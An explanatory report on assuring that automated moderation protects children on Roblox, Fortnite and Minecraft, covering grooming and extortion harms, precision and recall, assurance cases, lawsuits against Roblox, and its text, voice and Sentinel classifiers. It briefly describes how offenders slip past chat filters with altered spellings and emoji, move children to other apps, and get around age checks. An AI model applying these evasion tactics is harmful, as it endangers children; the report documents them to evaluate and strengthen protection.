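# Assuring that AI moderation protects children on user-generated gaming platforms

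## User-generated gaming platforms and the ways children come to harm on them

A user-generated gaming platform is an online service where users build games that other users play together. Roblox Corporation released Roblox in 2006. The platform consists almost entirely of such games, which the company calls "experiences". Fortnite, from Epic Games, is best known for its battle royale mode but also hosts "islands" that users make with Epic's editing software. Minecraft, which Microsoft owns, is a building game that people play alone, with friends, or on servers that other players run.

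Many players on user-generated gaming platforms are children, and they talk with people they have never met. Staff could not read or watch everything that players say and do. Roblox, for example, employs about 3,000 moderators, or roughly one for every 46,000 people who play on an average day. The companies therefore rely on automated systems to filter messages, check games and detect suspicious behaviour. Assurance means showing that these systems protect children, with evidence that someone outside the company can check.

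### From the home page to a conversation

A session on Roblox starts at a home page. In its second-quarter letter to shareholders, Roblox (2026) described a new version with five tabs: Home, Moments (short videos of games), Build (a tool that makes a game from written prompts), Chat, and Me. A recommendation algorithm chooses which games to show each player, and since April 2026 it has used 28 days of player behaviour instead of seven. When the player presses Play, Roblox places them in a server (one running copy of the game) with whoever else is in it. Two children who pick the same game at the same moment can therefore end up playing with entirely different people.

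Most first contact happens in that server, through the game's text chat or, for some users, by voice. Roblox also added a global chat in May 2026, which carried an average of 30 million messages a day in June, and it planned to bring friends' messages into the same window and add voice calls. eSafety's *Roblox*, a guide page from Australia's online safety regulator, describes social "hangouts" where people text, speak and build together in real time, and connection requests, which work like friend requests on social media. A user can have up to 1,000 connections, so someone met once in a game can stay in touch for months. Private messages and forum-style communities also let people stay in contact outside any one game. How much of this a child can use depends on age checks and parental settings.

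Players can also offer each other Robux, the Roblox currency, which costs real money and buys clothing, items and access to games. In September 2025 the Brazilian outlet Núcleo Jornalismo reported finding minors who took part in sexual role-play on the platform to obtain Robux.

Fortnite works in a broadly similar way. Players find islands through a page called Discover, which Epic Games plans to make the first thing players see, in place of the lobby (*State of Unreal 2026*, 2026). Minecraft works differently. *How Many People Play Minecraft?* (Lou P., 2025), a page from a company that rents out game servers, explains that Microsoft's own subscription service lets a player invite up to ten friends. Larger groups need a community or dedicated server, and Microsoft does not publish how many of these servers exist or how many people use them. A finding about moderation on Roblox, where one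 company runs the servers and the chat, may therefore not apply to a Minecraft server that a stranger runs on a rented machine.

### How many children play

Roblox's published daily user figures vary considerably by quarter. The platform averaged 151.5 million daily users in July to September 2025, according to Roblox's *Q3 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025), at the height of two hit games. Roblox's *Moving Beyond Self-Reported Age* (2026) gives 144 million for the last quarter of that year. The figure then fell to 132 million in the first quarter of 2026, as reported in Outlook Respawn's *Roblox Bets on Safety and Adults Over User Volume* (2026), and to 123 million in the second. The newest figure, from Takahashi's *Roblox grows revenues in Q3 by 16%* (2026), is 138 million for July to September 2026.

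Until recently, estimates of users' ages relied on the birth dates they typed in. Roblox now requires an age check before a user can chat, and in its *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* the company acknowledged that checked users were younger than the typed dates had suggested. At the end of June 2026, 57% of daily users had completed a check. Of the checked users, 35% were under 13, 38% were 13 to 17, and 27% were adults. These figures imply that at least 50 million children use Roblox on an average day. The total would be about 90 million if unchecked users had the same age mix, but there is no particular reason to think they do, since people who want to chat have more reason to get checked.

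Coverage has since grown. Roblox's chief executive, David Baszucki, put it at 64% of daily users by the end of September, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Roblox shares fall as it beats billings guidance but growth stalls* (2026). He also claimed that about 30% of Americans aged 13 to 17 use Roblox every day.

Epic and Microsoft publish much less than Roblox. Epic put Fortnite at more than 75 million monthly users in June 2026, and user-made games accounted for 47% of player hours that May, up from 38% a year earlier, according to Outlook Respawn's *Epic's UEFN payouts reached 1 billion since launch* (2026). Minecraft had 155 million monthly users in the quarter to September 2025, according to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as quoted by Simulation Daily. Microsoft had given no newer figure by November 2026. Monthly counts include anyone who played even once in a month, so neither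 figure is directly comparable with Roblox's daily count. Microsoft publishes no age breakdown for Minecraft, and there appears to be none for Fortnite. Without these breakdowns, nobody outside the companies can work out how many children play either game or the rate of harm per child.

### The main harms

Grooming means building a relationship with a child in order to exploit or abuse them sexually. It often looks like ordinary friendship for a long time, with shared games, gifts and secrets. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2024 that police in the United States had arrested at least 24 people since 2018 on charges of abducting or sexually abusing children they had groomed on Roblox. Another outlet, Aftermath, counted six more arrests in the first half of 2025. These counts understate the harm because they leave out every child who told nobody and every case the police could not solve.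 They are also a poor measure of how common grooming is among tens of millions of players.

Sexual extortion can follow grooming or happen within hours of a first message. The offender obtains a sexual image of the child, or pretends to have one, and threatens to share it unless the child sends more images or money.

Some harm comes from the games themselves. Users have repeatedly built games that depict sex clubs, where players act out sexual scenes through their avatars, and journalists have found under-age teenagers taking part in these games and helping to run them. Other games are too violent for the children who find them. Bullying can happen in any game, either through chat or through play, as when a group keeps shutting one child out or destroys what the child has built.

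Violent groups also look for recruits and victims on these platforms. The best known is 764, an online network whose members befriend children and then coerce them into sexual acts, violence or self-harm. In February 2026 the FBI's Boston office warned parents that such groups were contacting children through games including Roblox and Minecraft, then moving them to other services. It cited thousands of known cases nationwide. Canadian officials have given a similar warning, according to Outlook Respawn's *Roblox Advances Safety Goals While Expanding AI Team* (2026). Lone abusers and other distressed children can also encourage self-harm, so a system that looks only for known extremist names and symbols will miss some cases.

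The categories of harm overlap. A child may meet an adult in a sexual game, receive Robux from them, and later face threats over an image. A company could record this as one incident or three.

### One case, from a game to an abduction

In 2024, Bloomberg Businessweek traced the career of a Roblox developer whose case shows how contact in a game can lead to injury far away from it. He made a fan game based on Sega's Sonic the Hedgehog. Ben Simon, a Roblox user, published screenshots of the developer's alleged messages about abusing children and sent a Roblox employee a video compiling the allegations. Roblox closed the developer's account four days later.

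The developer then transferred the game to a friend's account and kept earning money from it. Roblox did not regard the game as a safety concern and declined to remove it. The game disappeared only when Sega complained of copyright infringement. In December 2021, the YouTube channel People Make Games released an interview with someone who said the developer had exchanged sexual messages with her when she was 12.

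The gravest harm took place outside Roblox. The developer paid an Uber driver to bring a 15-year-old from Indiana to New Jersey, where the developer lived and intended to abuse the child. A court sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

Roblox acted fairly quickly on its own platform once it had the evidence. But closing his account left him with his income and other ways to reach children, and a filter on Roblox chat could not have detected a car journey between two states. Offenders often evade a platform's moderation through an off-platform move, in which they persuade a child to continue the conversation on another service, such as the chat app Discord. Children also switch apps for innocent reasons. Roblox believes that friends already use outside communication tools for a significant part of the time they play together, so a request to switch apps is not suspicious in itself.

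### Why a game is harder to moderate than a video feed

An uploaded video is a finished file before anyone watches it, so a platform can scan it once, every viewer sees the same thing, and a reviewer can replay it later. Much less of a game is fixed in advance. Roblox can inspect the map, images and code before players arrive, but what a child encounters depends on what other people do during the game.

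A mother was trying out the games her five-year-old played when, in one called *Public Bathroom Simulator*, her avatar fell over and could not get up, and several other players acted out a sexual assault on it. The room, the avatars and the movements might each pass an inspection, because the abuse lay in how players combined them in three dimensions over a few seconds. Once the players left, nothing remained on display to report.

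Sexual games on Roblox are often short-lived because the platform tends to remove them quickly, so the people who run them use Discord to alert members whenever a new copy opens. Even if a platform removed every such game within an hour, children could still have entered each one before it was removed.

Conversations are also hard to moderate because their meaning builds up over many messages. A question about age, a compliment, a gift or an invitation to chat elsewhere is harmless between two children. When the same adult does all of these over two weeks, across four games and a private chat, the pattern is alarming, but a system that judges one message at a time would flag none of it. Reviewing longer stretches of conversation helps, though it requires storing more of what children say.

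The amount of material is also growing. Baszucki told shareholders in October 2026 that daily uploads of assets, the objects and images from which people build games, had tripled in a month. Users of the Build tool had already published more than 70,000 games, although Roblox had launched it in only four countries. Checking only the most popular games would not be enough, because the top ten accounted for only about 20% of the hours people spent on Roblox in the second quarter of 2026.

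Games have one advantage over video. A game server has to track where each player is and what each one does, so a platform that runs its own servers could reconstruct a scene in more detail than any video offers, provided it keeps the record. On a Minecraft community server, that record belongs to whoever runs the machine. Live streams and comment threads on video platforms share several of the problems found in games.

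### Counting hits and misses

Much automated moderation depends on classifiers, which are models that score content or behaviour for how likely it is to break a rule. The platform acts when the score is above a set threshold. Suppose a classifier scores 100 conversations, 10 of which are grooming.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grooming | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9 | 81 | 90 |
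| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the system flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 8 of 17, or 47%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the system flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Prevalence, also called the base rate, is the share of all conversations in which the harm occurs, here 10%.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. With a higher threshold, the system might flag only five of the grooming conversations and two of the harmless ones. Precision would rise to 71%, but recall would drop to 50%, and the system would miss five children instead of two.

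The real prevalence of grooming is surely far below 10%. If one in 10,000 of a million conversations were grooming, a system with the recall and false-positive rate in the table would catch 80 of the 100 harmful conversations and also flag 99,990 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct. A company that quoted only its 80% recall would be truthful but would omit most of what a parent, or a moderator with about 100,000 alerts to read, would need to know.

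Residual harm is the harm that still reaches children after every safeguard has acted. It includes the two missed conversations in the table, and can also include some of the eight that the system caught, if the flag came after the child had sent an image or moved to another app. A company therefore cannot determine residual harm from a classifier's score.

### What assurance adds

A company can do a great deal of safety work, such as building filters, hiring moderators, checking ages and closing accounts, and still be unable to show that children are safer. For example, Roblox reports that 64% of daily users have completed an age check. That figure measures how widely the company has applied a safeguard, but the number of children whom adults groomed that month could still have gone up or down.

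Outsiders currently have to ask companies for much of the basic information about children's use of these platforms and the harm they come to there. In August 2026 two US senators, Hawley and Durbin (2026), wrote to Roblox requesting user figures for each year of age from 5 to 17, the hours each group spends on the platform, and the number of reports of sexual exploitation or abuse of minors that the company received in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Even full answers would count only the abuse that somebody reported, and the senators would have to trust the company's figures.

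Assurance is meant to remove that dependence. It usually takes the form of an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a grooming detector, the evidence would have to include something like the table above, filled in from real conversations by people with no stake in the result. The hardest cell to fill is the one for grooming that the system did not flag, because nobody at the company has had a reason to open those conversations.

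## Turning "safe for children" into claims that can be tested

A company has to state an upper limit on how much grooming it believes happens on its platform before anyone can check how much the platform misses. "Safe for children" gives no such figure, so an assurance case replaces the phrase with claims that a measurement could show to be false.

### How an assurance case works

Engineers developed the method for industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where nobody can wait for accidents to find out whether a design is safe. Britain extended it to offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that operators submit a written case for each installation's safety to a regulator, because following a list of rules had not been enough.

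The case starts from one top claim about a system in a stated setting. Its author divides that claim into sub-claims that together should be enough to establish it, and keeps dividing until evidence such as a test result, a server log or a survey can settle each one directly. The author also lists the argument's assumptions and its defeaters, meaning findings that would show a claim to be false or its evidence to be worthless. The author should write down the defeaters before the results arrive, because otherwise a company can explain away any bad result.

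Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York adapted the method to machine learning in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2021). Developers first work out what the whole system must do to be safe and how much of that depends on the model. They turn this into requirements for the model, such as a minimum recall under stated conditions. They then justify, in turn, the training data, the training process, the tests on fresh data, and the way the model fits into the working system. The guidance is mainly for machines such as self-driving cars. In chat moderation, offenders study the safeguards and change their behaviour, so test results go out of date sooner.

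An assurance case can also be worthless. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and had treated the case as paperwork. A platform that has run since 2006 could easily make the same mistake.

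### A worked example: grooming by strangers

"Children are protected from grooming by strangers" is too vague to test. "Strangers" could mean any unknown adults or anyone the child first met on the platform, and "protected" could mean that safeguards exist or that they work. One testable version is that, in any three months, no more than 20 of every 100,000 children who use chat are groomed by someone they first met on the platform, including cases where the grooming continues on another service.

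The table divides "safe for children" into five sub-claims for an imaginary platform where 10 million children and 5 million adults use chat. The figures are all invented and cover July to September. Margins of error are at the 95% confidence level. A claim passes only if its whole margin of error is on the safe side of the limit.

| Sub-claim | Population | Measure | Limit | Result and margin of error |
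|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Adults who used chat | Share whom the platform placed in an age group for children | At most 1% | 0.7%, ±0.2 points |
| Contact rules | Attempts by accounts labelled adult to message children without an approved connection | Share that reached the child | At most 1 in 10,000 | None in 30,000 test attempts, so at most about 1 in 10,000 |
| Detection | Text conversations in which a stranger groomed a child | Share that the system flagged (recall) | At least 90% | 93%, ±3 points |
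| Response time | Correct grooming flags | Share where the platform cut off contact within 10 minutes of the flag | At least 95% | 97%, ±2 points |
| Residual harm | Children who used chat | Number whom a stranger from the platform groomed, on any service | At most 20 per 100,000 | 36 per 100,000, ±8 |

The first four claims pass, yet the top claim is false. The 0.7% of adults in the wrong age group amounts to 35,000 people. Suppose 3,000 of them are offenders who got there on purpose, for example by having a child take the age check for them, and each grooms four children, for a total of 12,000 conversations. The contact rules stop none of these conversations, because the offenders' accounts are labelled as children's. The detector flags 11,160 conversations and misses 840. Moderators respond quickly, but in a quarter of the flagged conversations, or 2,790, the child has already moved to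 another app. Adding the 840 missed conversations gives 3,630 children, or about 36 per 100,000.

Better performance on the first four measures would help, but some of the gap comes from how the claims are worded. The response claim measures time from the flag, when it should measure from the first harmful message. The detection claim leaves out voice chat. The age and contact claims cover only adults, although a 17-year-old can groom an 11-year-old.

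Each sub-claim also needs its own evidence, and each has a weak point.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | A finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | An outside firm rechecks a random sample of users | The person who passed the check is the one using the account | People are selling accounts that have passed the check |
| Contact rules | Test accounts try every known way to reach a child | The testers know all the ways | A new feature carries messages that the rules do not cover |
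| Detection | Independent reviewers label conversations, including ones the system did not flag | Reviewers can recognise grooming from the text | Police find grooming in conversations that reviewers called harmless |
| Response time | Logs show when each flag and block occurred | A block ends the contact | Offenders return through second accounts |
| Residual harm | A confidential survey of children, checked against police and helpline records | Children tell the survey what happened | Many known victims had answered "no" |

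Residual harm is the only sub-claim that comes close to the top claim, and it is by far the most expensive to test. Measuring a rate of 15 per 100,000 to within 5 would require a random sample of about 230,000 children. Even if the platform met the limit overall, the rate in one group could be far above it. At 15 per 100,000, the platform would have 1,500 victims. If 1,200 of them were among one million girls aged 11 to 13, the rate in that group would be 120 per 100,000, six times the limit. The limit should therefore apply to each age group separately, and to girls and boys separately.

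### Who should set the acceptable limit

A limit of 20 per 100,000 would allow up to 2,000 victims every three months on this imaginary platform. Few companies would want to publish such a number, but any platform with open chat has some rate of harm, whether or not anyone states it. Zero is the right aim but a poor limit to test against, because no sample can prove that a harm never happens. In practice, only a company that blocked all communication between strangers could promise zero harm.

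British safety law often requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal interpreted similar wording to mean that an employer must take a precaution unless the money, time and trouble involved are grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Under such a rule, a gaming platform would have to justify every safeguard it left out, and the duty would grow stricter as safeguards became cheaper or easier to adopt. But the company knows the burden of each safeguard far better than any outsider, and it may include lost playing time in that burden. A platform could also still be dangerous after taking every practicable step.

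A fixed numerical limit at least lets outsiders check whether a company has met it. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, suggested in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) that an annual risk of death of 1 in 10,000 was the most an industry should impose on a member of the public. Authorities can count deaths fairly reliably, but most grooming is never recorded, so a company could meet a fixed limit by looking for grooming less carefully. Whoever sets the limit therefore has to specify how to measure compliance as well. A fixed limit also gives a company little reason to improve after meeting it.

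The remaining option is to compare the platform with other places where children meet, such as schools, sports clubs and other apps. This has some appeal because a child who loses access to chat on Roblox may move to Discord, where the risk could be higher or lower. A fair comparison would need the same measure of harm per hour that children spend in each place, and nobody appears to have one. The kinds of risk also differ, since an abuser in a sports club may be a coach the family knows, while on a gaming platform the worry is more often a stranger. Almost any platform would also look acceptable when compared with a badly run service.

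The best arrangement is probably a fixed ceiling on residual harm, with a duty to reduce the risk below that ceiling as far as is reasonably practicable. The Health and Safety Executive combines the two standards in much this way. Comparisons would then help show whether the ceiling was sensible. A regulator or legislature should set the ceiling after hearing from parents, young people and survivors, and should publish the figure before anyone takes the measurements. The company should not set the ceiling itself, since it pays for the safeguards and earns money from the users.

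### What Nebraska and Los Angeles County allege

Roblox has mostly described its safety in much looser terms, and governments are now suing over the wording. The Nebraska Attorney General's *State of Nebraska v. Roblox Corporation* (2026), a complaint dated 4 March, lists 16 statements as false or misleading. The state wants an injunction, restitution and $2,000 for each violation of its consumer protection laws. It also accuses the company of negligence for failing to warn families. No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true.

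Some of the 16 statements, such as "Safety is in our DNA", are too vague to test. Others are too sweeping. According to the complaint, Roblox told parents on its website from 2008 to 2016 that it took "every precaution possible" to protect children. That claim would be false if Roblox had left out even one reasonable precaution, and the attorney general names several, including age verification and effective parental controls.

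Other statements sound measurable but omit details needed to test them. Roblox has described its moderation team as having "thousands of members". The Nebraska Attorney General objects that the whole company had only 2,474 full-time employees, and alleges that many moderators are poorly trained contractors overseas. Roblox's statement may be true if contractors count as members, but the company did not define the term. In 2022, an executive said that Roblox removed reported content "within minutes", but did not say how many minutes or what share of reports this covered.

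In 2024 Roblox's chief safety officer, Matt Kaufman, wrote that filters for users under 13 block "attempts to take conversations off Roblox". The state alleges that users get the names of other apps past the filters with altered spellings and emoji. If so, Kaufman's statement is false as written. If he had instead given the measured share of attempts blocked over a stated period, a few failures would not have disproved it.

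Nebraska also accuses Roblox of misrepresenting the "success metrics" of its moderation, but none of the 16 statements gives a recall rate, an error rate or a level of residual harm. They describe effort, speed and intentions, so even if the state won on every claim, the case would not establish how often the systems fail.

Los Angeles County sued Roblox on 19 February, two weeks before Nebraska did. In *The People of the State of California v. Roblox Corporation*, the county accuses the company of false advertising, unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. In announcing the suit, Los Angeles County (2026) asked for penalties of up to $2,500 per day for each violation.

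The county sees a "calculated contradiction" between two of Roblox's statements. Kaufman said publicly that any incident that puts a child at risk is "one too many". In its 2020 filing for a stock market listing, Roblox told investors that it could not prevent all inappropriate interactions. Both can be true, because the first is a moral judgement and the second is a prediction. But neither the parents who heard the first nor the investors who received the second learned how many incidents to expect.

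Report counts can be ambiguous too. US companies report suspected sexual exploitation of children to a national clearing house, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Los Angeles County points out that Roblox sent it 24,522 reports in 2024, up from 675 in 2019. The county treats the increase as a sign of how great the harm is. It could also reflect better detection, a greater willingness to report or growth in users, and the totals alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

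Both governments argue that Roblox could have introduced its recent protections much earlier. Nebraska alleges that none of them needed new technology, which is close to arguing that the risk was not as low as reasonably practicable. The argument is plausible for simple changes, such as restricting by default who can message a child. Both complaints rely heavily on news reports and on a 2024 report by Hindenburg Research, a short seller that stood to profit if Roblox's share price fell. The report could still be accurate, but a court would need to examine the underlying evidence.

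Roblox "strongly" disputes the county's claims and says it will fight them, according to *LACo Avoids 2 Challenges Against Roblox Over Child Exploitation Claims* (2026), an article on the local news site MyNewsLA. The company said that it builds the platform with safety at its core, monitors it for harmful content and communications, and does not let users send or receive images. An outsider could test the claim about images, but the rest of the response, like the statements in dispute, is not specific enough to test.

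On 31 August 2026 Judge Dean Kitchens denied two attempts by Roblox to end the case early, subject to a September hearing to finalise the ruling. One was a motion under a California law against suits that punish people for exercising free speech. The judge wrote that the county had shown "a probability of success on the merits" for each claim the motion challenged. This means the county has enough evidence to proceed, but it doesn't establish that Roblox deceived anyone. He also treated the safety statements as commercial speech, which the US Constitution protects less strongly. At another hearing in the case, a lawyer for Roblox urged the judge at least to trim some allegations on free speech grounds, according to Law360's *Roblox Struggles To Shake LA County Public Nuisance Suit*.

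Some other states have settled with Roblox.

### The family lawsuits and private arbitration

Families have brought many more cases than governments have. In June 2026 Roblox faced more than 150 child-safety suits in a combined federal proceeding and scores of others in state courts, according to Claims Journal's *Roblox Wants Deluge of Child Sex Abuse Cases Moved Out of Court* (2026). Loupia's *Roblox fait l'objet de près de 200 poursuites liées à des accusations* (2026) reported that by mid-November nearly 200 American families were accusing the company of letting adults pose as children to approach the families' children. The two counts may cover different cases.

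One plaintiff, whom Claims Journal identifies only as Myra, says she read Roblox's website and set parental controls before her eight-year-old daughter started playing. Later, the girl's school told Myra that the FBI had stopped a man in Australia from meeting her daughter. According to the lawsuit, he had posed as a child on Roblox and sent the girl sexual messages. A parent in Myra's position could see which controls existed but could not find out how often they failed.

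So far the families and Roblox have mainly fought over where to hear the cases. Roblox's terms of use require users to take disputes to arbitration, in which a private decision-maker rules in closed proceedings. The company calls arbitration "consumer friendly and cost effective". Julia Duncan of the American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, objects that companies choose the arbitration provider and so have a lot of control over the process. Discord, which some of the families are also suing, has a similar clause. Meta and Snap face comparable claims but have chosen not to enforce their arbitration clauses.

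By June several judges had refused to send the families' claims to arbitration, and Roblox and Discord had appealed, which has slowed the cases. One father, who alleges that someone groomed his 13-year-old son on Roblox, said his suit had been stalled since the previous year. In October 2026 a federal appeals court heard a related argument in another case, in which minors accuse Roblox and others of running an illegal gambling business. The owner of a gambling-related website wanted a trial on whether the minors had agreed to arbitrate. The judges were sceptical, and one asked whether he wanted nine-year-olds to testify about entering a contract, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Doubts Kids Agreed To Arb. Roblox Gambling Claims*.

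Whether a family's claim goes to court or arbitration also affects what the public can learn. In court, families can demand internal documents, which might include test results, staffing records and warnings from employees, some of which may become public at trial. Judges can seal sensitive material, and arbitrators can also order a company to hand over documents, but arbitration usually leaves much less on the public record. Even a full trial would mostly concern what happened to particular children, so it could show that a safeguard failed without showing how often.

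Congress may decide whether families can sue technology companies in court or must go to arbitration. Senators Hawley and Durbin introduced a bill in November 2026 that would let families sue in court even if they had accepted terms requiring arbitration, according to CBS News' *Hawley, Durbin introduce Roblox safety bill ahead of first-ever congressional hearing*. Survivors and experts then testified about grooming on Roblox before a Senate subcommittee, as Chatterjee (2026) reported on 27 November in *Survivors of sexual abuse told lawmakers about their experiences on Roblox*.

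## What the automated moderation systems do

How Roblox can moderate something depends largely on how much time it has before another player sees or hears it. Software can hold back a typed message for a fraction of a second, and an uploaded image for longer. Live speech reaches listeners straight away, a scene in a game does not exist until players create it, and grooming may become recognisable only after weeks of messages. Roblox runs separate systems for text, images, speech, scenes and grooming.

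Most of the moderation systems use transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, but Roblox's chat and voice models are much smaller than a chatbot and produce scores instead of text. Some other systems are multimodal, meaning they process several kinds of data together, such as images and words.

| System | What it judges at one time | Model | What follows a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
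| Text filter | A chat message | Many transformers, each for a different kind of violation | Roblox blocks the text before delivery |
| Personal-information classifier | A player's latest message and the chat before it | One transformer that handles many languages | Roblox blocks the text before delivery |
| Voice classifier | Up to 15 seconds of speech | A transformer that works directly on sound | The speaker gets a warning, then a suspension |
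| Sentinel | One user's recent messages, taken together | A comparison with stored examples of harmful and harmless chat | A human analyst investigates |
| Upload review | An image, sound, video or 3D object | Multimodal models, with human reviewers | Roblox rejects the upload |
| Scene system | A moment in a running game, as a player sees it | A group of multimodal models | Roblox closes the server after repeated violations |

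### Typed messages

When a player asks a child they have just met, "What school do you go to?", Roblox's text filter scores the question before the child sees it. The company started with a rule-based filter more than a decade ago and added a transformer around 2020 (Roblox, 2025). By 2024 the filter combined DistilBERT, a compact language model, with rules that match particular patterns of characters (Roblox, *Deploying ML for Voice Safety*, 2024). Roblox now uses many models, which process about 6.1 billion messages a day and can block a prohibited message within milliseconds.

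Roblox's technical posts give no recall or false-positive rate for the text filter as a whole. The company has said that its systems detected violations in as little as 0.01% of the roughly one trillion messages, images and other items that users produced between February and December 2024. That figure counts only the violations the systems caught, so systems that missed more would have produced a lower one. University researchers studied the filter from outside in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026).

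The question about school contains no offensive word, so the personal-information classifier matters more here. ROOST, a non-profit that distributes free safety software, uses the same question as an example of a message that contains no personal data but that a safety team would want to know about. Someone who asks a child for a phone number, a school or a username may be preparing to move the conversation off the platform.

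Roblox released the second version of this classifier to the public in August 2026. It is based on XLM-RoBERTa-Large, a language model that Facebook's researchers trained on about 100 languages. The classifier reads a player's latest message and as much of the earlier conversation as fits into 512 tokens, which are words or parts of words. It then gives the message separate scores for asking for personal information, giving it, and directing someone to another service. In the model card, which is the classifier's technical documentation, Roblox recommends thresholds of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.10 respectively. The low threshold for off-platform moves suggests that the developers would accept more false alarms to miss fewer of these messages. It does not necessarily mean acting on a 10% chance, because a classifier's scores need not match real probabilities.

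By default, Roblox blocks all personal information it detects in chat. When Roblox (2025) published the first version of the classifier, it relaxed the rule for adults and for users aged 13 to 17 who had verified each other as "Trusted Connections". The classifier's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of what people share in those conversations.

The first version of the classifier had a recall of 98% at a false-positive rate of 1% on English conversations labelled by Roblox's safety experts. This is a strong result, but if Roblox applied the classifier to all 6.1 billion daily messages at that threshold, it would wrongly block up to 61 million harmless messages a day. Roblox does not publish the threshold it uses.

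For the second version, the company reports F1 scores instead. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) in the formula 2PR / (P + R), and is high only when both are high. The grooming example in the first section, with a precision of 47% and a recall of 80%, has an F1 of 59%. On Roblox's newest internal test, the second version scored 91% and the first version 63%. Roblox had earlier reported 94% for the first version on an older, English-only test. The first version's score fell partly because the newer test gave it only one player's side of each conversation. Even so, the 94% alone would have given a parent little idea of how the classifier would perform on a harder set of messages. An F1 score also does not show how many of the errors are missed messages and how many are false alarms.

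### Voice chat

Roblox cannot block speech before other players hear it, so its voice classifier can only affect what the speaker does next. The classifier scores clips of up to 15 seconds. Roblox chose that length because three-quarters of the utterances it measured were shorter.

Roblox found it too slow and expensive to transcribe live voice chat and run the text filter on the transcript, but it used this method to label thousands of hours of recordings automatically. It then trained a smaller model on those labels to recognise violations from the sound itself, including the speaker's tone and volume. Automatic labelling saved years of manual work, although the voice model may have learned some of the text filter's mistakes. Human moderators labelled the recordings that Roblox used for testing.

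A second model decides the penalty. Users usually get an on-screen warning for a first violation and can lose access to voice chat for repeated ones. By mid-2025 the system responded within 15 seconds. Even a correct response cannot prevent a child from hearing the threat or sexual remark that triggered it.

The third version of Roblox's voice safety classifier covers 30 languages and eight kinds of violation, including sexual content, harassment and requests for personal information. *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages and Sharper Detection* (Roblox, 2026) reports that it detects 61% of violations at a false-positive rate of 1%, with each language weighted by its use on the platform. The detection rate ranges from 75% in Polish to about 30% in Arabic, Czech, Greek and Hungarian. Roblox also has trouble moderating Arabic text. *Roblox still lacks effective tools to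 moderate Arabic chat* (Al Shouk, 2026) reported that the company had disabled chat entirely in the United Arab Emirates.

Some of Roblox's descriptions of the voice classifier are easy to misread. The company said in 2025 that the latest version had "a recall rate that's 92% higher" than the first. Roblox's *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model* (2025) gives recall as 30.9% for the first version and 59.1% for the second, so it had nearly doubled but was still far below 92%.

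The recall figure also combines different kinds of violation. Roblox counted a clip as correct if the model recognised that it contained abuse, whatever the type. If swearing made up most of the abuse in the test, the classifier could have performed well overall while missing most sexual remarks. None of the eight categories is grooming, which would be hard to recognise from a 15-second clip.

Precision depends on how common abuse is. For English, Roblox reports a recall of 67.9% and a precision of 68.5%, which together imply that about 3% of the test clips contained abuse. If only 0.5% of live chat clips contained abuse, precision at the same threshold would fall to about 25%, and three of every four warnings would go to people who had broken no rule. Roblox recognised this problem in 2024 and said it had used conservative thresholds for its first warnings, which would have lowered recall.

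### Sentinel and the search for grooming

A player who asks a child about school might have a harmless reason, such as wondering whether they are classmates. Sentinel, which Roblox has run since late 2024, is designed for cases like this, where the warning signs lie in the pattern of a user's messages. It collects text chat in one-minute snapshots and combines the results over time.

Roblox (2025) described how Sentinel works when it published the code. Sentinel first converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Messages with similar meanings have similar embeddings. It then compares the embedding with two collections of examples. One contains ordinary chat from long-standing users with no safety violations. The other contains about 13,000 examples from conversations in which moderators had found clear evidence of child endangerment. The comparison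 uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

A message gets a higher score the closer it is to the harmful examples relative to the harmless ones. Messages that resemble neither set score zero. "Where are you from?" might raise a user's risk score slightly, but asking it once is not enough to send the case to an analyst.

Sentinel then combines the scores by measuring their skewness, which shows whether a few unusually high scores stand apart from the rest. An average would hide a few worrying messages among many ordinary ones. To calculate skewness, Sentinel subtracts the average from each score, divides the difference by the standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the scores are), cubes the result and averages the cubes.

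For example, two users might each send ten messages. Five of the first user's messages score 0 and five score 0.2. Nine of the second user's messages score 0 and one scores 1. Both users average 0.1, but the first has a skewness of 0 and the second about 2.7, so Sentinel would rank the second user as the greater concern. This approach also keeps users from looking dangerous just because they send more messages.

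The documentation for Roblox's *Sentinel* calls it a "high-recall candidate generator", meaning that the developers chose to accept false alarms to miss fewer real cases. Sentinel does not decide whether someone is a groomer. Human experts therefore have to check every suspicious case, as InfoQ's *Roblox Open-Sources AI System to Detect Conversations Potentially Harmful to Kids* (2025) points out. Roblox says its analysts are typically former CIA or FBI agents and other experts. Their decisions also supply new examples for the two collections.

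Roblox has not published Sentinel's recall on real conversations. The company said that in the first half of 2025, Sentinel helped produce about 1,200 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and accounted for 35% of the cases the company detected. If those reports made up the 35%, Roblox would have detected only about 3,400 cases in six months, yet it sent the center 24,522 reports during 2024. Roblox did not define "cases", but the term probably covers only certain kinds of report.

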